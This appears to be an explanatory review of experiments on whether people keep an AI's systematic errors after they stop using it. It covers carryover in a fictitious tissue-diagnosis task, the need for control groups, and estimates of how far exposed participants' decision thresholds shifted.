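# Do people keep an AI's errors after they stop using it?

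## What counts as keeping an AI's error, and how it is tested

An AI system's mistakes can mislead people while they are looking at its advice, and can continue to mislead them later, when they work alone. Researchers have long studied the immediate effect, beginning with older kinds of automation. Experiments on the later effect are recent, and Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, reported what they believed to be the first. The later effect matters most when a person's job is to check an AI, because a checker who has picked up the AI's mistakes will tend to approve them.

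In those experiments, a volunteer looks at square images that stand for samples of human tissue. Each contains 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow, scattered at random. The volunteer has to decide whether the patient has "Lindsay Syndrome", a disease the researchers made up. A sample is positive if most of its cells are dark and negative if most are light. For the first 60 samples, a label above the image gives a diagnosis that the volunteer believes came from an AI. The label is right for almost every kind of sample, but it always reads "positive" when 40% of the cells are dark and 60% are light, which makes the sample negative. The volunteer then sorts another 25 samples without labels. Some volunteers call the 40/60 samples positive. Many don't, but those who worked with the labels make this error more often than those who never saw them.

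### The terms

The AI here makes a systematic error, meaning a mistake in the same direction every time a certain kind of case comes up. An AI that mislabelled ten samples picked at random would be just as inaccurate overall, but it would give the volunteer no pattern to learn. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025), which reports a repeat of the experiment with medical students, uses "bias" to mean systematic error, with no ethical meaning.

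Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice while the machine is present. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, divides it into omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, and commission, where a clinician gives up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. The tissue task tests only commission.

Carryover is the part of an AI's influence on a person's judgement that remains after the AI stops giving advice. Vicente and Matute call it "inheritance", Greengrass calls it "mis-skilling", and Vicente and colleagues call it "transmission", by analogy with disease, in which a pathogen may mutate in its new host. Carryover becomes generalisation when people apply the AI's error to cases on which the AI never gave advice.

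Deskilling differs from keeping an AI's error because it is the loss of a person's own ability through lack of practice, whether or not the AI was wrong. A radiologist who has relied on an accurate AI to examine scans for five years may have lost skill without having any AI errors to copy. Greengrass distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which the ability fails to form.

A single experiment can look for all of these if it has a control group of people who do the same task without ever receiving the AI's advice.

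| What to look for | When | On which cases | Pattern in the exposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | AI on | Those the AI gets wrong | More errors than the control group |
| Carryover | AI off | The same kind | Still more errors than the control group, in the AI's direction |
| Generalisation | AI off | Kinds the AI never advised on | The AI's wrong label chosen more often than in the control group |
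| Deskilling | AI off | All kinds, including those the AI got right | More errors than the control group, in no particular direction, and worse than the same people did before |

Vicente and colleagues made most of these comparisons in one set of data. On the kinds of sample that the AI had labelled correctly, students who had used the AI did very slightly better than the control group once they worked without it, which is the opposite of deskilling. So a period of using an AI can leave a person a little better on some cases and much worse on others, and an overall accuracy score would combine the two effects.

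### The basic experiment, step by step

The version with medical students, which shows the design most clearly, began with training. Each of the 86 students classified six samples presented in order of difficulty, then the same six in shuffled order. Anyone who got fewer than five out of six right had to reread the instructions and start again, and a second failure would have meant exclusion. Later errors therefore can't come from students who never grasped the rule.

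The researchers then randomly assigned 43 students to each of two groups. Both groups read the same description of a diagnostic AI that might or might not be connected. The researchers left out how accurate the system was because they didn't want to create trust or distrust.

In the assisted phase, the part of an experiment in which the AI gives advice, all the students sorted 60 samples, ten at each of six colour ratios. The exposed group saw the AI's label with each image, while the control group saw only the image. The labels were right for 50 samples and wrong for the ten with a 40/60 ratio. None of those ten appeared among the first ten samples, so that the exposed group would see correct labels before wrong ones.

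Participants received no outcome feedback, meaning they were not told the right answer after a decision. This makes carryover more likely, because a student who learned after each sample that the label had been wrong would have had good reason to stop believing it. In some real jobs, people eventually learn the right answer.

In the unaided phase, both groups sorted 25 more samples in the same order, with no labels. Five were 40/60 samples, which tested carryover. Another five had equal numbers of dark and light cells. The rule gives no answer for these 50/50 samples, and the AI had never labelled one, so students' answers can't be counted as errors. The measure for these samples is instead how often students chose the label that the AI had wrongly given to 40/60 samples.

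The 50/50 samples test whether a person has adopted the AI's decision threshold, the point on a scale of evidence at which the answer switches from one to the other. The correct threshold is 50% dark cells. An AI that labels samples with 30% dark cells negative and those with 40% positive behaves as if the threshold were somewhere between 30% and 40%. Someone who has adopted that threshold will also call a 50/50 sample positive.

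The test needs a control group because unaffected people do not necessarily split the 50/50 samples evenly. Students in the control group chose the AI's label 39% of the time. If the exposed group had chosen it 50% of the time, comparing that result with chance would not have shown the 11-point difference between the groups.

The researchers also swapped the meaning of the two colours for some participants, so that the AI's error was a false positive for some and a false negative for others. This kept a general tendency to answer "positive" from being mistaken for carryover. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran the same two phases in three experiments, but only the last had a group that worked without AI throughout. They added this group to rule out response tendencies that participants already had. The first two experiments compared groups that all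 received the AI's advice, which can show whether a warning helps but not how many errors the AI added.

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, object that the significance tests in the medical-student study treat its 215 responses as independent. The responses came from 43 students who each judged five samples, and a student who misjudges one 40/60 sample will probably misjudge the next, so they are far from independent. This doesn't affect the group averages, but it means the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

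### Why before-and-after is not enough

People's test results change even without an AI, because people improve with practice, get tired, and forget. A simpler design, which tested people before and after they used the AI but had no control group, would attribute these changes to the AI.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 124 participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order from a list of constraints. Everyone worked without AI in the first and last phases. In the middle phase, some could buy hints from an AI that was always right, at a low or a high price in points, while others had no AI. From the first phase to the last, the number of objects correctly placed per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-price group and 1.32 in the low-price group.

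Everybody improved. Anyone looking only at the cheap-hints group would conclude that the AI had done no harm and perhaps some good. Next to the control group, the same people gained about a third less than they might have. (The evidence for that difference is weak: it passes only a one-sided test at the 10% level.)

Some proposed measures have this problem. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, define a "Human Cognitive Drift Rate" as a person's later unaided performance minus their earlier unaided performance, divided by the time between. They take any value of zero or above to mean that the AI has preserved or improved the person's ability. The cheap-hints group would easily meet this standard. Fatigue produces the opposite mistake, because if everyone makes more errors towards the end of a long session, a before-and-after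 measure will count the increase as an effect of the AI.

A drop in performance when the AI is removed does not by itself show that the AI has damaged the person. Someone who loses a calculator halfway through an exam slows down at once, even though their arithmetic skills haven't changed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress the difference between depending on a useful tool and having changed through using it, and the initial drop can reflect both. Comparing people who have lost the tool with people who never had it, while both groups work without it, helps separate the two.

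Even that comparison can be skewed by exclusions, as Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found in their own study, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants solved fraction problems, and one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 model in a sidebar that disappeared without warning before the last three problems. On those three, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could meet that requirement by asking the AI for the answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

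The second experiment based exclusions on a pretest that everyone took without AI. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions its members had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups went through the same interruption. The gap shrank to 0.20 standard deviations (71% against 77%). These corrections may not account for the whole reduction, since different people took part, but it would be rash to treat the first experiment's figure as the effect of AI. Neither gap is carryover, because the AI's answers were correct and there was no systematic error to keep.

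### The effect at a given time

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues put the requirement into a formula. Let X be whatever the experiment measures, for instance the share of 40/60 samples that people misclassify. The effect at time t after the AI was last in use is then

effect(t) = X at t after the AI history − X at t after the comparison history

No person lives through both histories, so in practice the two terms are averages over two groups, and random assignment justifies treating the groups as alike at the start. The comparison history can also include AI used in a different way, such as deciding before seeing its advice. The effect is then relative to the comparison chosen, so two studies with different comparisons may be measuring different things.

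Both terms must also be measured at the same t, which can be difficult to arrange. In the last of their 2023 experiments, Vicente and Matute had one group work with the AI first and alone second, while the other group did the reverse. This design helps test whether order matters, but it left no group in the second half that hadn't seen the AI's advice. One group also made its unaided judgements after 40 samples of practice, while the other made them at the start.

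The change in the effect between two times has two parts:

effect(t₂) − effect(t₁) = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the comparison group)

A shrinking gap between the exposed and control groups doesn't prove that the exposed group is recovering. Suppose the exposed group misclassifies 30% of the critical samples both today and next week, while boredom raises the control group's error rate from 5% to 15%. The gap falls from 25 percentage points to 15, although the exposed group hasn't improved.

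This happened in an experiment by Corbett and Tangen, in which people with strong misconceptions about psychology talked either to an AI that argued against the misconception or to one that chatted about something neutral. The AI was correcting an error rather than introducing one, but the arithmetic is the same. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that, on a 100-point scale of belief, the corrected group was 36.6 points below the neutral group straight afterwards and 20.8 points below it two months later. Belief in the corrected group had risen by only 6.0 points. The other 9.8 points, about 62% of the narrowing, came from the neutral group, whose members had grown less convinced without anyone correcting them. The gap shrank by over 40%, but that figure overstates how much of the correction wore off.

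The 62% figure is uncertain because a fifth of the neutral group had dropped out by two months, and other assumptions about the missing people give figures from 39% to 64%. Part of the neutral group's decline may also be a statistical artefact, since the experiment targeted each person's most strongly held misconception and extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle.

### The share retained

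To compare experiments that differ in difficulty, it helps to express carryover as a fraction of the influence the AI had while it was on. The share retained is the exposed group's excess errors over the control group in the unaided phase, divided by its excess errors in the assisted phase:

share retained = (exposed − control, AI off) / (exposed − control, AI on)

In a hypothetical experiment with the AI on, the exposed group gets 40% of the critical cases wrong and the control group 10%, an excess of 30 percentage points. With the AI off, the figures are 25% and 10%, an excess of 15 points. The share retained is 15/30, or 0.5. Dividing 25 by 40, without the control group, would give 0.63, which is too high because it counts errors that people make with or without an AI as errors they kept.

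A share of one half describes a group as a whole. It would be the same whether every person kept half of their extra errors or half the people kept all of theirs and the rest kept none. The difference matters to anyone assigning people to check an AI's work, and only data on individuals can show which case holds.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the AI had little effect to begin with. Suppose the exposed group makes 14% errors with the AI on and 12% with it off, against 10% in the control group both times. The share retained is again one half, 2/4. If chance moved the 14% up to 17%, the share would be 0.29, and if it moved it down to 11%, the share would be 2, as if people had kept twice what they were given. In the earlier example, the same three points would move the share only between 0.45 and 0.56. Di Santi and Florida have a similar problem with their own ratio, the AI's performance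 divided by that of the human and AI together. It goes above 1 whenever the pair does worse than the AI alone, and they advise against reading it as a literal proportion.

The share retained cannot be calculated for 50/50 samples, because the AI never labelled any, so the fraction has no denominator. Generalisation therefore has to be reported as a difference between the groups. Where the share retained can be calculated, the group differences should still be reported beside it, because half of 30 points and half of 4 points are the same share but represent very different numbers of misdiagnosed patients.

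## Experiments in which people repeat the AI's error after it is switched off

In the three experiments that Vicente and Matute published in 2023, participants who had not yet seen any AI advice misjudged only 5% to 7% of the 40/60 tissue samples, the kind that the AI always labels wrongly. So when a group that has seen the AI's labels makes many more errors than that on these samples, the labels are the likely cause.

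### Three experiments from 2023

Experiment 1 tested only whether people follow the wrong labels, and had no unaided phase. Among 169 psychology students, those who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone.

Vicente and Matute added the unaided phase in Experiment 2. They recruited 199 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave 100 of them the AI's labels for the first 60 samples. With the labels on screen, this group got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, while the control group got 6% wrong. After the labels disappeared, the group that had seen them got 18% wrong and the control group got 5% wrong. The first group's error rate had roughly halved, but it was still more than three times the control group's (p = 0.004).

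Error rates varied widely between people, so the 18% average does not describe a typical participant. If every exposed participant had had the same 18% chance of misjudging each of the five unaided 40/60 samples, individual error rates would have had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The published standard deviation is 31 points, so some participants must have kept making the AI's error on most of the samples while others made it rarely or never.

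The difference was smaller for the 50/50 samples, which the AI had never labelled. Exposed participants put an average of 2.91 of the five (58%) in the category that the AI had wrongly given to 40/60 samples, against 2.15 (43%) in the control group. Vicente and Matute expected the control group to answer these at random, but its scores had a standard deviation of 2.0, well above the roughly 1.1 that five coin flips would give. Many people apparently settled on one answer for 50/50 samples, with or without AI, and the AI's labels seem to have changed which answer some of them settled on.

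In Experiment 3, all 197 participants worked both with and without the AI, some starting with it and others without it. Each phase had 40 samples, ten of them 40/60, so the AI was wrong a quarter of the time instead of a sixth. The instructions and screens showed participants when the AI was connected and when it was off.

People who had the AI first got 37% of the 40/60 samples wrong with it and 33% wrong without it. Vicente and Matute conclude that errors did not fall after the AI was switched off. But their test, which compares the last five 40/60 samples of the assisted phase with the first five of the unaided phase, gives p = 0.085, so a modest fall is possible. They also found no significant drop in errors between the first five and the last five 40/60 samples of the unaided phase. On 50/50 samples, people who had the AI first chose its category 74% of the time, compared with 53% for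 the group that judged its 50/50 samples before seeing any AI advice.

### Working alone first

Experiment 3 also tested whether working without the AI first protects people from its errors. Vicente and Matute predicted that it would, but it didn't. The group that began alone got 7% of its 40/60 samples wrong, and its error rate rose to 37% once it started using the AI, the same as among people who had the AI from the start. In the second half of the experiment, people who could see the AI's wrong labels did hardly any worse than people who had seen them only in the first half.

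This is limited evidence that people can follow bad advice even on a task they have shown they can do. Nobody told these participants that they had been getting more than nine in ten of the difficult samples right, so they had no particular reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's. They also never worked alone again after using the AI, so the experiment can't show whether earlier practice would have helped them stop repeating its error after it was switched off.

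### Noticing that the AI is wrong

At the end of Experiments 2 and 3, the researchers asked participants whether they had detected any errors in the AI's advice. In Experiment 2, 58% of the exposed group said they had. In Experiment 3, 80.7% of participants said so, perhaps because a larger fraction of the labels were wrong.

Experiment 2 can't show whether noticing the AI's errors helps people avoid repeating them, because the 42% who noticed nothing could have made all of the group's extra mistakes. Experiment 3 is more informative because even if the 19.3% who noticed nothing had misjudged every 40/60 sample, the error rate would be only about 19%, and the group that had used the AI first had an error rate of 33% without it. Unless that group contained far more people who noticed nothing than the other group did, some people who knew the AI made mistakes must have gone on repeating them.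 They may have known that it was sometimes wrong without knowing on which samples, since the question didn't ask about that.

### Medical students

Vicente and colleagues repeated the design of Experiment 2 with 86 first-year and third-year medical students, who they thought might take a diagnostic task more seriously than paid volunteers and so rely on the AI less. Students who used the AI followed its wrong labels just as often as the volunteers had, misclassifying 35% of the 40/60 samples. They kept more of the error than the volunteers had, still misclassifying 26% after the AI was switched off. The control group misclassified 1% in both phases. On 50/50 samples, the students who had used the AI chose its category 76% of the time and the control group 39%, a gap of 37 points, compared with 15 in Experiment 2 and 21 in Experiment 3.

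Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues object that the significance tests treat each student's five answers as independent. This objection weakens the published p-values, but a rough check shows that it does not threaten either finding. (It does not apply to the 2023 tests, which used each participant's own totals.) In the worst case, every student would have answered all five 40/60 samples in the same way, so their five answers would count as only one. About 11 of 43 students would then have made the AI's error, against at most one of 43 in the control group. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.003 for that difference. For the 50/50 samples, the same method gives about 33 students against 17, with p ≈ 0.001.

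The evidence that exposure to the AI helped on samples where it had been right is weaker. In the unaided phase, the exposed students made almost no errors on these samples, while the control group got 2% of them wrong. With 43 students judging 15 such samples each, 2% is about 13 mistakes, and two or three inattentive students could have made them all.

Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that the students got better at the task. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single shift in the decision threshold could produce both the gain and the harm. A student who now calls a sample positive when at least about 35% of its cells are dark will get samples with 40% dark cells wrong, but will also be less likely to miss a true positive with 60% dark cells, because that sample is now further from the threshold. The student should also make a few more mistakes on samples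 with 30% dark cells, which are now closer to the threshold.

The error rates from Experiment 3 (2023) fit this account. Working without the AI, people who had already used it got 1% of the 60/40 samples and 5% of the 30/70 samples wrong, compared with 4% and almost none for people who had not yet used it. The differences are small, the samples were easy, and the two groups worked unaided at different points in the session. But the differences are in the direction expected if the threshold had moved, and a general improvement in skill would not have increased errors on the 30/70 samples.

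### How much of the error stayed

The papers do not report what share of the error people retained after the AI was switched off, but it can be calculated from the published error rates. The table also includes Experiment 3 of Vicente and Matute's 2026 study of warnings, in which one group used the AI without any warning and another worked without AI throughout.

| Experiment | AI on: exposed / control | AI off: exposed / control | Excess errors, on then off | Share retained (calculated) |
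|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Experiment 2 | 35% / 6% | 18% / 5% | 29, then 13 points | 45% |
| 2023, Experiment 3 | 37% / 7%* | 33% / 7%* | 30, then 26 points | 87% |
| 2025, medical students | 35% / 1% | 26% / 1% | 34, then 25 points | 74% |
| 2026, Experiment 3, no warning | 35% / 4% | 24% / 6% | 31, then 18 points | 58% |

*Borrowed from the first phase of the group that began without AI.

The excess with the AI on is about 30 points in each experiment, whether the participants are paid volunteers or medical students, but how much of it remains after the AI is switched off varies.

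The 87% figure is the least certain. Experiment 3 of 2023 had no group that worked without the AI throughout, so the calculation uses the 7% error rate of people who had just started the task as the baseline for both phases. Tiredness or practice might have changed that rate by the second phase. Most of the error would still have been retained, with the share at 77% if the baseline had risen to 10% and 93% if it had fallen to 5%.

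Sampling error is a bigger problem. For the two 2023 figures, the published standard deviations give rough 95% ranges of about 18% to 71% in Experiment 2 and 54% to 120% in Experiment 3. These ranges assume that a person's errors in the assisted phase are unrelated to their errors in the unaided phase, which is almost certainly false and probably makes the ranges too wide. Because the ranges overlap, the experiments don't establish a real difference in how much of the error people kept, and it would be premature to look for the feature of Experiment 3 that made the error persist.

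All four shares may also somewhat overstate how much of the AI's influence remains once it is switched off. In both of the 2023 experiments with an unaided phase, participants who started with the AI followed its wrong labels more often on the second five 40/60 samples than on the first five. The same rise appeared in 2026. The assisted-phase figures average over both halves, so they understate the AI's influence just before it was switched off. Dividing by the higher figure from the second half would give a smaller share.

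About half or more of the AI's effect seems to have remained a few minutes later. Exposure to the AI added 13 to 26 errors per hundred critical samples that people then judged alone.

### Limits of the tissue task

The most serious limitation of these experiments is that they tested people only a few minutes after the AI was switched off. In the 2026 experiment, the unaided phase directly followed the assisted one, and the whole session took about 13 minutes on average, including instructions and practice. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but they measured nothing that could support this. In the later paper with medical students, Vicente and colleagues are more careful and ask for tests after a "washout period", a gap without AI long enough for temporary effects to fade. Without such tests, the experiments can't distinguish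 an error that vanishes overnight, which would matter little to a hospital that rotates its staff weekly, from one that lasts for years.

Vicente and colleagues argue that if a flawed AI can mislead people even in a simple task, where the right answer is plainly visible, it should do more harm in complex cases, where its mistakes are harder to spot. That is plausible while people are using the AI, but less obvious after it is switched off, because the disease was invented and participants knew nothing about it except a rule they had learned minutes earlier. A radiologist has years of cases to weigh against a few dozen wrong labels. The volunteers also had little at stake, since in 2026 they received £1.30 for completing the task and their mistakes could not harm a real patient.

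Outside experts made similar points about the 2023 study in Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*. Joseph Kvedar, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School who edits the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, called the design "almost flawless" as psychology but saw very limited implications for physicians and the tools they use, since the study involved neither trained professionals nor approved diagnostic software. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology went further, saying "the premise is not consistent with medical imaging". Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, thought the novel finding was that the error persisted. The experiments show that carryover can happen quickly, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens at work.

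Because participants received no outcome feedback, the experiments apply best to work in which mistakes stay hidden.

### Other research groups, real AI systems and professionals

Lucía Vicente, Helena Matute and their collaborators produced all the results in the table using one task, and no independent group seems to have published a replication. The effect has appeared each time they looked for it. They preregistered their plans for the second and third experiments of 2023 and all three of 2026, which limits the scope for choosing a favorable analysis afterwards. But any weakness in the task would be present in all of these studies.

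The nearest independent work supports one part of the picture. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants saw recommendations that the researchers had generated with OpenAI's GPT-4 model and calibrated to be 70% accurate. Others had no AI, or had tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. To separate a person's ability from their decision threshold, the researchers used signal detection theory, which defines the threshold as

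c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of genuine themes the person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who accepts more themes of both kinds has a lower c, which means they require less evidence before accepting one.

All three versions of the interface that included a recommendation lowered c relative to the control group, by between 0.19 and 0.34. The version without a recommendation did not change it significantly. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the shift. Participants who knew more about the subject were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds moved just as much. Benk and Miller take this to mean that experts are as susceptible as novices, but that goes beyond the evidence, because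 the participants were members of the public with more or less knowledge of a word game. The experiment gives independent evidence that an AI's recommendations can move a person's threshold, but it had no unaided phase, so it can't show whether the threshold moves back.

Evidence on professionals is mixed, and it too comes mostly from people who still had the AI's output in front of them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested physicians, including 105 in the first experiment, who had an average of 13 years' experience. An AI labelled fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a drug, and the physicians decided whom to treat. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each category recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Although the physicians saw the outcome after each of the 60 decisions, the labels still influenced whom they treated,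 and they struggled to learn that the drug worked equally well for both groups.

The error is hard to notice partly because following the AI's labels distorts the evidence. Suppose a physician treats 80% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 60% of the others. About 60% of the first group will recover and 50% of the second, only because more of the first group got the drug. The AI will seem to have been right to a physician who looks only at recoveries. The labels stayed visible throughout, so the study didn't test whether the error persists after the AI is switched off. It also isn't independent of the tissue studies, because Matute was involved in both. Still, it makes it harder to assume that clinical experience or seeing outcomes is enough to expose an AI's error.

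*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study with a conflicting result. When a language model gave wrong diagnoses with fluent explanations, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. One possible reason is that physicians could use what they already knew to judge a diagnosis, whereas Vinas and colleagues had invented a drug that nobody could know anything about. If so, professionals may be fairly safe from an AI's errors in areas they know well, but no safer than anyone else where they have nothing to compare the advice with. People who never follow a wrong recommendation would presumably keep fewer errors after they stop using the AI, but neither study took the AI away to test this.

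Kwong and colleagues published a case study of professionals using a real AI system, a model that predicts a kidney obstruction in children. According to Vicente and Matute, a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing the model's predictions, and Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. This is the closest result to the tissue finding outside the laboratory. But the study had no randomly assigned control group, so it can't separate the model's influence from everything else the clinicians were learning at the time, and what they picked up was not necessarily a mistake.

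The main result against carryover comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares the errors of language models with those of human forecasters across categories of question. If forecasters were absorbing the models' errors, the correlation between the two should have risen after ChatGPT appeared, but it fell from 0.87 to −0.28. This doesn't rule out carryover, because nobody assigned forecasters to use or avoid AI, and the later questions may have differed in ways that changed the correlation.

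*The Oracle's Fingerprint* attributes the high starting figure to language models having learned human errors from their training data, so a model may simply confirm a mistake the forecaster already makes. In the tissue experiments, by contrast, people hardly ever make the error unprompted, so it stands out clearly against the control group. Where an AI and its users already share a mistake, the control group will make it too. Subtracting one group's errors from the other's could then give a figure near zero, even if using the AI had made people much less likely ever to correct the mistake.

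## Why the error stays: a learned rule, slow readjustment or trust in the source

Once the labels disappear from the tissue task, nothing on the screen points people to the wrong answer. If people who saw the labels still give that answer more often than people who didn't, the labels must have changed something in them. There are four main possibilities for what changed.

People may have learned a new decision threshold. After seeing the AI call 40/60 samples positive, they may need fewer dark cells to call a sample positive themselves. People may also stop looking closely at the cells while the AI's label is available, and take time to start again once it is gone. Vicente and Matute raised both possibilities in 2023 and leaned towards the learned threshold. People may also have had good reason to trust the AI, since nobody told them it was wrong and they could infer that it had detected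 something they had missed. Or someone who has answered "positive" to several 40/60 samples may keep doing so out of habit, whatever they now think of the AI.

| Explanation | 60/40 samples, equally hard, which the AI labelled correctly | Errors during the unaided phase | If people learn that the labels were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold | Fewer errors than the control group | Roughly steady | Errors fall as people relearn the threshold |
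| Slow return of attention | More errors than the control group | Fall towards the control group's rate | Little change, unless the news makes people look harder |
| Trust in the AI | No more errors than the control group | Roughly steady | Errors disappear |
| Repeating one's own answers | No more errors than the control group | Roughly steady | Some errors remain |

Several of these could be true at once. The learned threshold and trust in the AI are especially hard to tell apart, and a formula helps to show why. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model the judgement of a person who has an AI's advice as a product of three odds:

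odds of "positive" = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

In a perfectly rational person all three exponents are 1, while someone who gives the AI too much weight has a β above 1. After the AI is switched off, the middle factor drops out, so carryover has to come from one of the other two. If attention is slow to readjust, α would be below 1, and the person would give too little weight to how the cells look. Trust in the AI would raise the prior odds that a sample of this kind is positive. But someone who already expects a positive needs to see less dark before calling a sample positive, so raising the prior odds has the same effect on answers as lowering the threshold. Counting errors therefore can't distinguish trust in the AI from a lowered threshold. An experimenter would have to change what people believe about the AI and see whether the error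 goes away.

### The size of the shift

The published results for the medical students are enough to estimate how far the threshold moved. Suppose that a person perceives the true share of dark cells plus some random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and answers "positive" whenever the perceived share is above a threshold T. The chance of a "positive" answer to a sample whose dark share is s is then

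P(positive) = Φ((s − T) / σ)

where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. (For students with the colours swapped, "positive" here stands for whichever answer went with mostly dark samples.) There are two unknowns, T and σ, so two answer rates are enough to find them.

Without the AI, the exposed students in the study by Vicente and colleagues gave the AI's answer to 26% of the samples with 40% dark cells and 76% of the samples with 50% dark cells. Their threshold is the dark share at which they would give that answer half the time. If their answers follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, 40% is 0.64σ below the threshold and 50% is about 0.71σ above it. The ten points between 40% and 50% therefore equal 1.35σ, which makes σ about 7.4 points. The threshold is 0.64 × 7.4 points above 40%, or about 44.8% dark.

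For the control group, the rates of 1% and 39% correspond to z-scores of −2.33 and −0.28. Ten percentage points therefore equal 2.05σ, so σ is about 4.9 points and the threshold is 40 + 2.33 × 4.9, or about 51.4% dark.

On average, using the AI moved the students' threshold by six to seven percentage points. If the AI's own threshold is taken as 35%, the middle of its possible range, the students had moved about 40% of the way towards it. If they had all adopted a 35% threshold and judged as precisely as the control group, they would have got about 85% of the 40/60 samples wrong.

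The next table keeps σ at the control group's 4.9 points and moves only the threshold.

| Dark cells | Correct answer | Predicted errors, threshold at 51.4% | Predicted errors, threshold at 44.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Negative | Almost none | 0.1% |
| 40% | Negative | 1% | 16% |
| 60% | Positive | 4% | 0.1% |
| 70% | Positive | Almost none | Almost none |

The lower threshold produces more errors at 40% dark and fewer at 60%. Across the three kinds of sample that the AI had labelled correctly, the predicted error rate falls from 1.3% to 0.1%. This is close to the observed difference between 2% in the control group and almost none in the exposed group. The shift alone could explain the exposed group's small advantage on these samples.

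In a study by Cabitza and Vicente that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, a moved threshold could also be mistaken for better skill. The study tested whether medical students had learned a hidden sign of disease, but the right answer was "positive" in every case with that sign. Students who had only become more likely to say "positive" would have scored higher too.

This calculation can't distinguish between people requiring less dark and people seeing the samples as darker, because both would produce the same answers. A single threshold for the whole exposed group also doesn't quite fit the data. With σ at 4.9, the model predicts that exposed students would give the AI's answer to 16% of the 40/60 samples and 86% of the 50/50 samples, but the real figures were 26% and 76%. Raising σ to 7.4 makes the model match those two rates, but it then predicts about nine mistakes in the 645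 judgements of other samples. The published error rate rounds to zero, which allows about three. The group's answers change more gradually between 40% and 50% dark than they would if everyone had the same new threshold, but its members don't seem to have become less precise. That could happen if their thresholds moved by different amounts.

### Many small shifts or a few large ones

An average threshold of 44.8% may not match any individual's threshold, since perhaps some people adopted the AI's rule and the rest ignored it. The spread of individual error rates gives a rough test of this. In Experiment 2 of 2023, the spread was too wide to be explained by luck alone. The table shows where the published standard deviations fall between two extremes. In one, everyone has the same chance of error. In the other, some people get every critical sample wrong while the rest perform like the control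 group.

| Experiment (AI off) | Everyone alike | Observed | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Experiment 2 | 17 points | 31 points | 36 points |
| 2023, Experiment 3 | 15 points | 38 points | 44 points |
| 2026, Experiment 3, no warning | 19 points | 32 points | 40 points |

In each case, the observed spread is closer to, but still below, what we would see if everyone either kept the whole error or dropped it. Plausibly, a minority kept almost all of the error, many people dropped it, and others kept some of it.

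The 50/50 samples also suggest that some people shifted their threshold only part of the way towards the AI's. On the all-or-nothing account, about 14% of the exposed group in Experiment 2 of 2023, 28% in Experiment 3 and 25% of the medical students had adopted the AI's rule. If these people put every 50/50 sample in the AI's category and everyone else answered as the control group did, 51%, 66% and 54% of the 50/50 samples would be put in that category. The actual figures were 58%, 74% and 76%. Chance could explain the first two gaps, but it is a less plausible explanation for the 22-point gap among the medical students. Some students who judged the 40/60 samples correctly had probably still shifted their threshold enough, for example to about 45%, to change their answers to the 50/50 samples.

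Individual error rates could have spread out even if the AI had moved everyone by the same six points, because people may have started with different thresholds. Even in the control groups, people varied widely in how they answered 50/50 samples. But an equal shift would leave the estimate of σ unchanged, and σ was larger in the exposed group each time: 8.9 points against 6.8 in Experiment 2, 9.1 against 6.4 in Experiment 3, and 7.4 against 4.9 among the medical students. These differences all point towards unequal shifts, but the evidence is weak because each estimate rests on only two answer rates.

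A researcher could settle the question by measuring each person's threshold before and after they used the AI, with samples in finer steps, such as 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% dark. The changes would cluster around one value if everyone had moved a little, but would form two clusters, one near zero and one further out, if a few people had moved a lot. None of the published tissue experiments tested the same people alone both before and after the AI, and they gave each person only five or ten critical samples in the unaided phase. But Vicente and Matute have posted their 2023 data online, so anyone could at least count how many people in Experiment 3 got none of the ten critical samples wrong, how many got all ten wrong, and how many fell in between.

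### Slow return of attention

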